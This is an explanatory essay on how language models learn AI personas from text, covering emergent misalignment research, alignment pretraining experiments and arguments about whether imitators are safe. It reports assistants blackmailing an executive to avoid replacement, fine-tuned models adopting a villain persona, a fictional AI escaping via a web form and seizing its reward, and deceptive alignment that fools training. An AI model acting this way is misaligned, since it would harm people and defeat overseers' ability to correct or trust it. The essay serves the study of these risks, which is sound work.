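In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

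The researchers identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model began to write like a comically evil character, and when they reduced it in the fine-tuned models, much of the harmful behaviour disappeared. Several of the other nine features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

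Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a range of characters in pretraining, some of them bad, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because such a character would give that advice. The rest of the character's behaviour then comes with it. They got the same result with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for inaccurate answers without giving it examples to copy. A reward carries much less information than thousands of written answers, which suggests that the training activated something the model already had. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

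Later work supports this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a question could help predict how harmful its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. The outcome therefore seems to depend partly on associations the model already had before it was fine-tuned on the bad examples.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace the characters back to the web. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions harmful. They also found that increasing a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62% of its answers harmful. Increasing randomly chosen features in the other three models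 had almost no effect.

The researchers next searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many described villains, manipulation or domination, often on fan pages about fictional characters or in blogs and opinion pieces on politics and morals. Others were first-person accounts of abuse. The search doesn't prove that such pages created the features, because it shows only a correlation and used an open corpus in place of the models' secret training data.

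The researchers also fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, which didn't reliably make the models harmful. Gemma 3 gave at most 5% harmful answers after training on cleaned-up versions of the human-written text, and at that point 32% of its answers were incoherent. It gave 10% harmful answers, with much less incoherence, after training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, only 4% of its answers were harmful. Both the subject matter and its presentation as an assistant's reply therefore made a difference. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role without teaching the model a new one.

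### Whose conduct is it?

The fine-tuned model's answers look more like those of a stock villain, whose author wants readers to know at once that he is bad, than those of a real person the model might have copied. A real saboteur who hides security holes in a client's code wants to keep the client's trust. He has no reason to announce that AI should rule the world, or to give a bored stranger dangerous advice about old medicines. Few if any people behave like the model in all these respects.

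If so, emergent misalignment is partly copied fiction and partly a mistake about which author to copy. It may also come from copying sarcasm. People who write terrible advice as a joke expect readers to get the joke, but an assistant can do real harm if it gives the same advice to someone who needs help, or acts on it with access to a bank account. Each part of this behavior comes from humans, though no human would have combined the parts in this way.

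Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) raises the same question about more deliberate behaviour. The researchers put finished assistants from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each assistant learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan, and some did so in most runs.

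The scenario was artificial. The researchers invented the company, planted the two facts where the assistant would find them, put little else in the inbox to distract from them, and left few other ways to prevent the replacement. The results therefore show that models could behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would in an ordinary office.

There are at least three plausible explanations for the blackmail. The models could have been copying human conduct, since some people do resort to blackmail when they are about to lose their jobs. They could also have been completing a story. In fiction, a secret that turns up early usually matters later, so an email about an affair next to one about a replacement makes blackmail a likely next event. If so, text about AI may have supplied part of the plot. Finally, post-training may have taught the assistants to pursue a task persistently,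 so that they treated replacement as an obstacle.

The study can't separate these explanations, because every model in it had been through both pretraining and post-training. Researchers could learn more by running the scenario on base models and their post-trained versions, and by making the threatened employee a person instead of an AI. If a base model wrote blackmail as often for a human employee as for an AI, that would support the explanation that it copies people or stories about them. If blackmail became common only after post-training, imitation would be a poor explanation.

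Emergent misalignment doesn't require safety training. It appeared in a base model, and Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. But something has to select the bad character from the mixture of authors the model learned in pretraining, and in all these experiments the researchers did this by fine-tuning the model.

### Taking the harmful text out

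If the bad characters come from web text, developers could remove that text from the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues cite recent attempts to improve finished models this way, and others that add carefully chosen examples of good behaviour in midtraining. They call filtering a promising complement to fixing models afterwards, but they couldn't afford to pretrain a model again without the documents they had found, so they didn't test filtering on them.

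Their search does show how hard it would be to decide what to remove. Documents about villains and domination came from relatively few topics, so a filter could target those topics. But the documents that activated the sarcasm features came from all over the web and shared only a mocking tone. For some features, no topic accounted for more than about a tenth of the top documents. A filter strict enough to catch these documents would also remove a lot of satire and criticism.

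Some of the text is also useful. A model that never read first-person accounts of abuse might be worse at helping someone who describes being abused. Similarly, Jurafsky and Martin found that models trained on filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity. Removing examples of deception would also remove material that can help researchers recognise deception inside a model.

Filtering also helps less when the context already points to a bad author. In the earlier programmer example, a filter that reduced the careless authors' share from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of a flawed first line from 5.9% to 1.5%. But after two flawed lines, the chance that the next line is flawed would fall only from 49.8% to 48.1%. A filter would therefore be most useful for ordinary users. It would do less to stop someone who deliberately tries to bring out the worst in a model, unless it removed a type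 of author so completely that the model never learned to imitate it.

Repairing a model after training can take much less work. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had made harmful by training it on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the harmful answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. But the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the harmful persona without fully removing the coding habit that triggered it.

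Developers can also check the much smaller set of examples they use late in training. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was bad. One reason may be that honest programmers write insecure code fairly often, so a mixture of good and bad code looks more like carelessness than sabotage. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the model gave no harmful answers in the tests. Developers who monitor such features might therefore get an early warning, at least for characters they already know to look for.

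### Are human faults easier to live with?

Cohen accepted that imitations of people might behave badly, but he thought this was a much smaller problem than an AI pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with human life. A copy that gets human values slightly wrong is still far from indifferent to people. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, he wrote that if the training data came from well-adjusted people, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange things got for the imitations. He also expected human habits to restrain the imitations, because people "optimize lazily and with common sense".

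He thought that people in charge could control even billions of imitations if they were only as intelligent as humans. They could watch everything the imitations did, decide what information reached them, and reward them at almost no cost. He argued that managing vast numbers of people is an old problem, and that history suggests it can be solved.

His critic in that exchange doubted that anyone had solved it robustly, and worried about what such power would do to the people who held it. Cohen himself had called these conditions a dictator's dream. So the arrangement could bring back the problem of human safety, this time with the real humans in charge.

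Still, human faults are familiar, and people have experience guarding against them. Companies require two signatures on large payments because employees sometimes steal. Courts, auditors and newspapers exist partly because officials lie. Nobody has comparable experience with a mind whose aims are unlike anyone's. The results on emergent misalignment support Cohen to some extent, since Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The models' harmful behavior was also easy to spot, and a small amount of training largely reversed it.

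But these safeguards were designed for people and rely on human limits. A thief can't be in a thousand offices at once, and a corrupt official usually needs others to cooperate. Running many copies of an imitator could remove both limits. Whether a far more capable imitator could threaten everyone is a separate question.

The safeguards also assume that a person's character is fairly stable. An employee who gave sensible advice at her interview won't start recommending crimes because she is asked to format her answer differently. The evidence on language models is less reassuring. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code, including some models that had seemed harmless when asked normally. They also trained a model to behave badly only when a particular word appeared in the request.

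## What does a model learn from what people write about AI?

A crime novel demonstrates how to write a novel and describes how someone robs a bank. A model trained to predict the novel learns to write like the novelist and also learns something about bank robbers. Web text contains demonstrations of most kinds of human writing, but it can't contain human demonstrations of how a powerful AI behaves, because no human has ever been one. It does contain many descriptions of powerful AI, in science fiction, film summaries, news articles and research papers about how AI might go wrong.

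The early proposals didn't have this problem, because the operator acted in the AI's place. In Christiano's remote-control scheme, the system learns to do what the operator did, such as sending the household robot to the kitchen. If she thinks robots are bound to rebel, that matters only if it changes her commands. If someone asked the system about robots, it would repeat her opinion without treating it as a guide to its own behaviour.

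When someone addresses a base model as an AI, it has to predict what an AI would say, with no operator to copy, and much of its evidence is what people have written about AI. Models can pick up a statement in training and act on it in a quite different context. For example, a model trained on hundreds of articles saying that a certain assistant always replies in German might reply in German when a user calls it by that assistant's name, even if its training data included none of the assistant's replies.

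### A predictor that takes itself for a character

In the 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern Branwen (the essayist whose comment GPT-4 recognised) imagines how this could end badly. A researcher leaves an experimental system called HQU to train overnight. Its training includes predicting text, and one of the texts is a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy, on a page explaining that powerful AIs may behave well at first and later turn on people to pursue some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. HQU notices that Clippy's training would have looked just like its own. It predicts better if it supposes that it is Clippy, so it gives that idea a probability of about 0.001%.

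HQU then begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack computers. It treats these actions as evidence that it is Clippy, because Clippy would be more likely to take them than another AI would. The probability it assigns to being Clippy reaches 0.1% and keeps rising. When HQU comes across a badly written web form, it predicts what Clippy would do and uses the form to copy itself to another computer.

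HQU acts on such a small probability because it also trains on a reward. It works out that Clippy could seize the computers that calculate the reward and set it as high as it liked. If that reward were more than 100,000 times HQU's usual one, even a 0.001% chance of getting it would be worth more than the usual reward.

A pure predictor has no such reason. At temperature 1, a model that gave a 0.001% probability to Clippy being the author would write as Clippy in about one of every 100,000 samples. But its own output could still mislead it, as *Shaking the foundations* warned. If it happened to write a few lines that only Clippy would write, Clippy would become the most likely author of the next line, just as two flawed lines of code make a careless programmer the most likely author of the third line.

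Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in three steps and leave out the reward:

1. A system trained to imitate human text comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the way it expects the story to continue.
3. In the story, the AI takes control of humanity and causes its extinction, so the system does the same.

They add that Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. They doubt the first step because the system has a better explanation of its data, and a true one, which is that people on Earth wrote it. Someone could still deliberately open a text with such a story, but they argue that the system would continue it as a human author would, and that no human author knows how to take over the world, so the text would describe a takeover only in general terms. If you wrote such a story in an online document,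 they point out, your character wouldn't take over the real world, even if its actions went straight to an internet terminal as you typed.

Their doubt about the first step is reasonable for a base model that continues ordinary web pages, but weaker for a finished assistant. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, which is true, so it can be right about who is speaking and still go wrong because it has learned a bad idea of how an AI behaves.

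The argument about human authors relies on what a single author doesn't know. A novelist writes that the AI "slipped past the firewall" because she doesn't know how to get past one. A model may have read manuals by people who do, just as the burglary described earlier combined the knowledge of a locksmith, a neighbour and a thief. If the model is continuing a novel, it should still write the vague sentence, because novelists do. But if its output goes to a computer as commands, a vague sentence is an unlikely continuation, and the model will write a command that might work. HQU escapes by typing database commands into a web form, a trick that many programmers know.

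The reply therefore works well against a complete plan for taking over the world, which the model would have to invent because the corpus doesn't contain one, but less well against the ordinary crimes that such a story includes. Blackmailing an executive, for example, requires no more knowledge than a thriller writer has.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

The simplest way to find out whether descriptions of AI affect a model's behaviour is to change the descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters that had read different things about AI. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four main versions were:

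- *Unfiltered*, which kept whatever the corpus said about AI.
- *Filtered*, for which a list of keywords removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The list caught 9.3% of the pretraining data.
- *Extra bad AI*, which added documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action, meaning one that goes against what their developers want. These made up about 1% of the training text.
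- *Extra good AI*, which added about as many documents in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

Other language models wrote the extra documents, which included research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction. Each one explained what an AI did in a particular situation and why it didn't do the alternative.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offered an AI two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts and the other 1,503 from textbook chapters. The extra documents covered only the situations in the questions from articles and podcasts.

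The researchers also made versions by adding the extra documents only in the final billion tokens of training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Base model, situations in the documents | Base model, other situations | After post-training, situations in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra bad AI throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
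| Extra bad AI at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Extra good AI throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Extra good AI at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that reading about bad AI makes a model worse. A model that had only become more confused could show the same rise. The 74% is much better evidence, and so is the effect of the good documents, which was large and carried over to situations they didn't cover.

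Adding good descriptions also worked better than removing the existing ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was trained on almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it hadn't learned what to consider, while the good documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Before post-training, the filtered model also gave more manipulative and callous answers than the unfiltered one on a personality test. The researchers think its answers were closer to guesses because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. A commenter on the online announcement of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that filtering makes models better aligned overall but has some harmful side effects.

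In one experiment, the researchers added public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI to the training data, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories helped far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions, possibly because most of a novel isn't about AI. Another possible reason is that the successful documents closely resembled the test questions, which Tice and colleagues think may be the main reason they worked. So these experiments show that a model can learn how to act from descriptions, but not how much harm ordinary science fiction has done.

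### Does the effect last?

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, closely based on the recipe for Olmo 3. The models trained on about two million example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen extra text about good AI throughout its earlier training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

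Some of the results are hard to explain. The model trained on documents about bad AI throughout training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a model exposed to bad behaviour early on represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But the model given such documents at the end of pretraining stayed worse than the unfiltered one. The model trained on documents about good AI throughout got slightly worse after post-training, with its rate of bad behaviour rising from 9% to 13%. The researchers think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with users' harmful requests, not with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power.

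OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size with ordinary training, chose the misaligned action at a similar rate, 8% of the time, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The comparison is rough because OLMo 2 is more capable and had different post-training, but it suggests that a model can have a low rate of misaligned choices without added descriptions of good AI.

The good documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on risky advice, according to O'Brien, one of the paper's co-authors. This makes sense if the documents changed which character the model associates with AI without removing the bad characters it can play. Training on thousands of examples of bad advice could then still lead the model to play one of them.

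The experiments had other limits. The models were small, the researchers couldn't afford to repeat each run, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than resisting temptation during a long task. The good documents slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

### Larger models and the companies' own accounts

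Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to small models. Young and colleagues at Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, used Nemotron, a model with 120 billion parameters. They trained it on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by an invented token, but are otherwise aligned. The model's misbehaviour was then largely confined to that mode, so descriptions of AIs can even teach a model when to misbehave.

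OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports preliminary experiments with a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers added training on fictional scenarios about AIs after pretraining and before the reinforcement learning that improves a model's abilities. The differences between models remained after the reinforcement learning, both on multiple-choice questions and in chats. The evidence so far is more mixed for tasks in which a model uses tools.

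Anthropic has blamed descriptions of AI for one of its models' use of blackmail. In a 2025 test much like Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). It also said that its post-training at the time had made the problem neither better nor worse. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who name science fiction as the most likely source.

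If Anthropic is right, the model was completing a story about AI, not copying human blackmailers or pursuing a task too persistently. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make this plausible, but they used much smaller models and didn't test for blackmail. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's explanation. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says that *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of its attempts to improve Claude, doesn't give enough detail for anyone to replicate the work.

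Anthropic also said that training Claude on demonstrations of good behaviour wasn't enough, and that its best methods involved teaching Claude why misaligned behaviour is wrong. The documents that worked for Tice and colleagues gave reasons too. It is a little surprising that reasons help an imitator, which is supposed to learn from what its demonstrator does. But many kinds of author might do the right thing in one situation, and a reason gives more information about which kind is writing and what they would do in other situations.

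### When the likely author is a machine

Corpora now contain text written by AI as well as descriptions of it. People post their conversations with chatbots, websites publish articles that chatbots wrote, and developers add machine-written text on purpose, as Tice and colleagues did. These texts show how an AI writes, but no trusted operator produced them. Imitative amplification would also train a model on text that an AI helped to write, but a chosen human would give every final answer.

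*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including how people write web pages and how developers collect and filter them. If machines write some of those pages, a good predictor has to predict machines as well as people.

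Their example comes from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland essay about jobs and society that ended with a line crediting an AI writer. When the researchers put the question of authorship at the start instead, the model named the author as Sophia. In the first case, it may have recognised its own text as machine-written, or it may have learned that such a line at the end of an article usually names an AI. Its post-training could also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When the researchers tried again later, they got different text.

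Hubinger and colleagues think that imitating people, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe, but that imitating AI systems isn't, because the AI being imitated might be dangerous. They expect this problem to grow as machines write more of the web. They also expect it to grow as machines improve, because excellent work becomes evidence of a machine author. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

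An invented example shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose one machine-written research paper in 1,000 is brilliant, but only one human paper in a million. A paper's brilliance then multiplies the odds that a machine wrote it by 1,000. The probability that a machine wrote a brilliant paper is 9% if machines write one paper in 10,000, and 99% if they write one in ten. A user who asks a base model for better work than people usually produce may therefore be asking it to imitate a machine.

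Machine-written text enters the training data both from the web and from developers who add it. The amount from the web is hard to measure, because pages are seldom labeled as human- or machine-written and text from a good model is hard to tell from a person's. But developers know how much they add themselves. In the versions that Tice and colleagues trained on extra documents throughout, the added text made up about 1% of the training data.

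Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for something no human has achieved, such as a full solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. A model might predict that the answer was most likely written by a hostile superintelligence trying to manipulate its readers. It could do so even if its training data included nothing by such a system, because it can learn from people's descriptions that one could exist.

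Cohen and Hutter's point about authors applies here too, because a model can't write a cleverer deception than it can devise. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a weaker model wouldn't reproduce a superintelligence's output correctly, but they think its best guess could still be dangerous. They compare the model to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human.

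They mainly propose asking the model to predict people doing difficult work in a world without AI. They also suggest labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that users can request a more specific kind of page, such as one from before machines wrote much of the web. But a page from 2015 that solved a problem nobody had solved by then would be very unlikely, and the less likely the requested page is, the more probability a good predictor has to assign to strange explanations for it.

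Imitation also fails if a model recognises that it wrote the text it is continuing. Any continuation it writes will then be a correct prediction of its own output, so the requirement to predict accurately no longer rules anything out. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this for commercial reasons, because a model that could produce any output on this basis would be useless.

Finished assistants will write as an AI in any case, so Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers can instead try to change what the model expects an AI to be like. That may work, but it gives up the early proposals' reason for trusting an imitator. A model that behaves well as a result is copying a character from documents that other language models wrote, and no human has shown how that character would act.

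## Would a far more capable imitator of humans still be safe?

A future imitator might plan far better than today's models and run as a great many copies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that even such a system would probably not cause human extinction.

### An imitator that took over would be a bad imitator

The paper's preprint opens by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

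The argument relies on indistinguishability, which has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a judge watches either the human or the imitator and then guesses which it was. Let ε be the largest amount by which any method of judging can make the guess "imitator" more likely for the real imitator than for the human. One possible method is to guess "imitator" only if some event E happens. So for every event E,

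P_imitator(E) ≤ P_human(E) + ε

If E is "takes control of humanity and lets everyone die", the human's probability is close to zero and the imitator's is at most about ε.

The inequality always holds, but it's only useful if ε is tiny. Cohen and Hutter expect training to make it small, because all the optimisation in imitation learning aims to make the model indistinguishable from humans. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to defend every step of the story. They reply to six such stories. One is Branwen's, about a predictor that believes it is a character, and the other five describe how training might produce something other than a faithful copy.

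### A goal inside the predictor

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People often suggested that an oracle would be safe because it wouldn't need any goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose problem-solving strategies, gather information and improve its own code. Cohen and Hutter adapt this to imitators:

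1. Imitating a human means predicting what the human would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
3. Some part of the system makes those decisions, with accurate prediction as its goal.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. That part recognises this and takes control.

Suppose the system is predicting a detective novel, and this part decides whether to spend more computation on a suspect's alibi or on the author's style. Each choice changes the calculation, which ends when the system outputs a prediction. Cohen and Hutter argue that the part would learn to expect effects only within the calculation. A theory in which its choices also affect the rest of the world, perhaps through electrical interference with another machine, is more complicated and explains no more of its experience. Engineers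 build computers to prevent such interference, so the part would have no evidence of it until after causing it for the first time.

Even if a system must understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people, Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge covers only what does happen. To plan, a part of the system also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently, and connecting its possible choices to the outside world makes the theory more complicated.

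Their reply is convincing for a system that learns from a fixed record and makes one prediction at a time. It is less convincing for the oracle Yudkowsky had in mind, which gathers its own information and rewrites its own code, and so has plenty of experience affecting things. A language model that searches the web before it answers is somewhere between the two.

### Hypotheses planted from outside

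Christiano's argument, from a 2016 blog post, is much stranger. As Cohen and Hutter retell it, a good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data, because they suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them and might believe they are the source of what it sees. They broadcast at random, and occasionally their broadcast matches everything the predictor has seen. Then they insert a well-timed "mistake", something no human would do, which leads to the construction of an AI that serves them. Christiano thought this argument might be correct, but he did not think it was likely to be.

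The reply relies on the preference for simple explanations that such a predictor is supposed to have. In the usual formal version, an explanation that takes b bits to write down starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. The beings have to choose a world worth influencing, and they have to pick Earth and the exact place the data comes from. A rival explanation, that the data simply comes from such a world, needs the same choices but no beings. If describing the beings takes another 20 bits (an invented figure), their explanation starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, and the data never raises its weight relative to the rival's.

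Christiano had suggested that specifying where the data comes from takes so much information that a cleverer explanation could be simpler. Cohen and Hutter point out that an explanation involving the beings needs the same information. They add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, people should accept the same explanation for everything they have ever seen.

In an online exchange, Christiano didn't dispute the point about location, but Cohen and Hutter say later conversations left his position unclear. The argument also needs a predictor that gives significant weight to the possibility of alien broadcasters, and it's hard to see why training a neural network on text would produce one. Cohen and colleagues designed their cautious imitator, which queries its human when its candidate policies disagree, to withstand this kind of well-timed mistake.

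### Planning that is simpler than human planning

People plan, so a system that learns to imitate their decisions should learn to plan as well. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that the system would learn a slightly different kind of planning. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only so much of something, while the system learns to plan without these limits. A planner without them has a reason to gain power whatever its goal is.

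One reader took Krueger to mean human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal. Krueger clarified that he was worried about superhuman planning, because it is presumably simpler to describe than human-like planning. For example, "make the best move" is a shorter rule than "make the move that a tired club player would make".

But the simpler rule also has to fit the data. Suppose superhuman planning is 20 bits simpler than human planning, and so starts out about a million times as plausible. If each recorded decision is twice as likely under human planning as under superhuman planning, the two are equally plausible after 20 decisions. After 40, human planning is about a million times as plausible. Cohen and Hutter also consider a mixed rule, under which the system plans like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few, but they find it too cumbersome to be a likely result of training.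 People also couldn't accidentally train a system only on optimal decisions, since they generally can't recognise such decisions.

Krueger called the point about fitting the data a very good argument, but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He pictured neural networks learning through a series of sudden insights. A network might discover planning in general first and the limits people put on their planning only later, with a dangerous period in between. But a half-trained network would have to be very capable and have some way to act to do harm in that period, and in pretraining it only assigns probabilities to existing text.

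A more serious problem is that a decision counts as evidence only if the two planners would decide differently. A superhuman planner might buy groceries much as a person does. The difference would be clearest when someone has a chance to gain lasting power, and few recorded decisions are of that kind. Still, history books and biographies describe many people who had such chances, and none of them took over the world.

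Krueger listed reasons why his worry might not matter. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and developers could choose a type of model that is bad at planning.

### Planning borrowed from simulated people

The next argument comes from a January 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky, not from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He pointed out that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must itself contain those abilities. Cohen and Hutter say the argument has a second step, that this reasoning ability will discover that control over humans is the best means to its ends and so will take control. But the tweet's wording supports only the first step.

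They reply that a planning routine doesn't carry out its own plans. It needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what each action does. Given the goal of manufacturing computers and the use of a keyboard, it might return a plan to send certain emails and pay money from a bank account, but no computers get made unless somebody carries it out. An imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would type. The routine also needs to plan only as well as the people it predicts, which Cohen and Hutter describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality".

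The first half of this reply no longer holds if developers connect the imitator's output to a real email account, because the predicted emails get sent. The second half still holds, because if the imitation is accurate, the plan is one the person would have made.

### A part that only pretends to imitate

In 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors described a possibility they called deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter apply it to two neural networks that predict the training data equally well. One computes what a human would do and outputs that. The other also computes this, but a part of it that pursues some other goal controls the output. That part detects that it is in training, and predicts that the training program will change it if it departs from human behaviour and that its output will later affect the world. So it outputs the human answers until training ends, and then seeks control.

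Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that deceptive alignment could happen. Its examples were reinforcement learning agents, not imitators. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why they wouldn't expect deceptive alignment in an imitator.

One concerns what the hidden part would believe. Its choices affect a single prediction, after which the training program adjusts the parameters and moves on. Training favours the hidden part only if it improves that prediction, and it can do that without thinking about the world after the next adjustment or regarding the network that developers eventually release as "itself".

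Their other reason is that the hidden part does nothing useful during training, since it only approves the human answer every time. They therefore expect training to replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers then train it only on pictures, its parameters will adapt to that task and it will gradually lose the ability to name artists.

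How quickly this happens could depend on the network's design. Suppose the hidden part controls a switch with a setting g between 0, which blocks the human answer, and 1, which lets it through. In one common design, training adjusts the hidden part in proportion to g(1 − g). This is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at g = 0.9999, so the part would change about 2,500 times more slowly at the higher setting. Many training programs also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken a useless part anyway. Cohen and Hutter don't claim their argument is conclusive, and they say networks that reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it.

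Web text now also includes detailed descriptions of how developers train language models. A model can therefore learn the facts that the hidden part would need, but learning those facts doesn't give the model a goal that makes them useful.

### What a test can show

Deceptive alignment exposes a weakness in the argument that an imitator is safe if it is indistinguishable from a human. In the strongest sense, an indistinguishable imitator would make the same decisions as the human, with the same probabilities, in every possible situation, including those where nobody is watching and it could seize power. Such an imitator is by definition as safe as the human it imitates, but nobody can check that a system meets this definition without giving it a real chance to seize power.

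Any test that people can run covers far fewer decisions than a highly capable imitator might make. If an imitator behaves acceptably in a million independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of unacceptable behaviour is below three in a million. At that rate, a system that makes a billion decisions could still behave unacceptably 3,000 times, and even this limit applies only if its later work resembles the trials.

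More trials don't help detect a capable actor. If a faithful copy and an actor would both pass every ordinary test, passing is no evidence of which one the system is. Someone who started with a 1% estimate that the system was an actor should still hold that estimate after a million passes. One critic in an online discussion compared this to a bank that gives job applicants an honesty test. The test may work well for students from the local college, but it's almost worthless if the bank has also advertised on a private forum for brilliant con artists. The critic's advice to the bank was to avoid attracting con artists. The equivalent for an imitator is to understand what kinds of system its training tends to produce, which is why the dispute over the five arguments matters.

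Developers could also let the judge inspect the network. In Christiano's scheme, Eva judges only actions, but a judge who can see inside the network might find a plan to take control before the network acts on it. A judge at least as capable as the imitator should be able to recognise such a plan, since recognising it is probably no harder than inventing it. But Krueger didn't expect anyone to have a near-perfect judge by the time it was needed.

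Some people hope to rule out actors, which imitate a person while pursuing a hidden goal, by choosing the simplest model that imitates a person well. They reason that a hidden goal adds unnecessary complexity. Krueger also reasoned from simplicity, but feared superhuman planning because it seemed simpler than human planning. Until someone can measure the simplicity of real networks, both intuitions are weak evidence.

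### From an ideal imitator to a language model

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies to language models only if those models resemble the imitators in their argument. Those imitators copy a human, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that developers train language models on almost all written text, so imitation doesn't limit a model to one person's abilities. Such a model could also write its own software tools and search through possible plans faster than people can.

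This objection is mainly about ability. None of the millions of people who wrote the training text has taken over the world, so a takeover would be as bad an imitation of them as of one trusted operator. But Cohen and Hutter also rely on how few people would accept human extinction. That is a weaker safeguard when a prompt can make a model continue as almost any kind of author, including people who write that humanity should die out and novelists whose villains try to cause its extinction.

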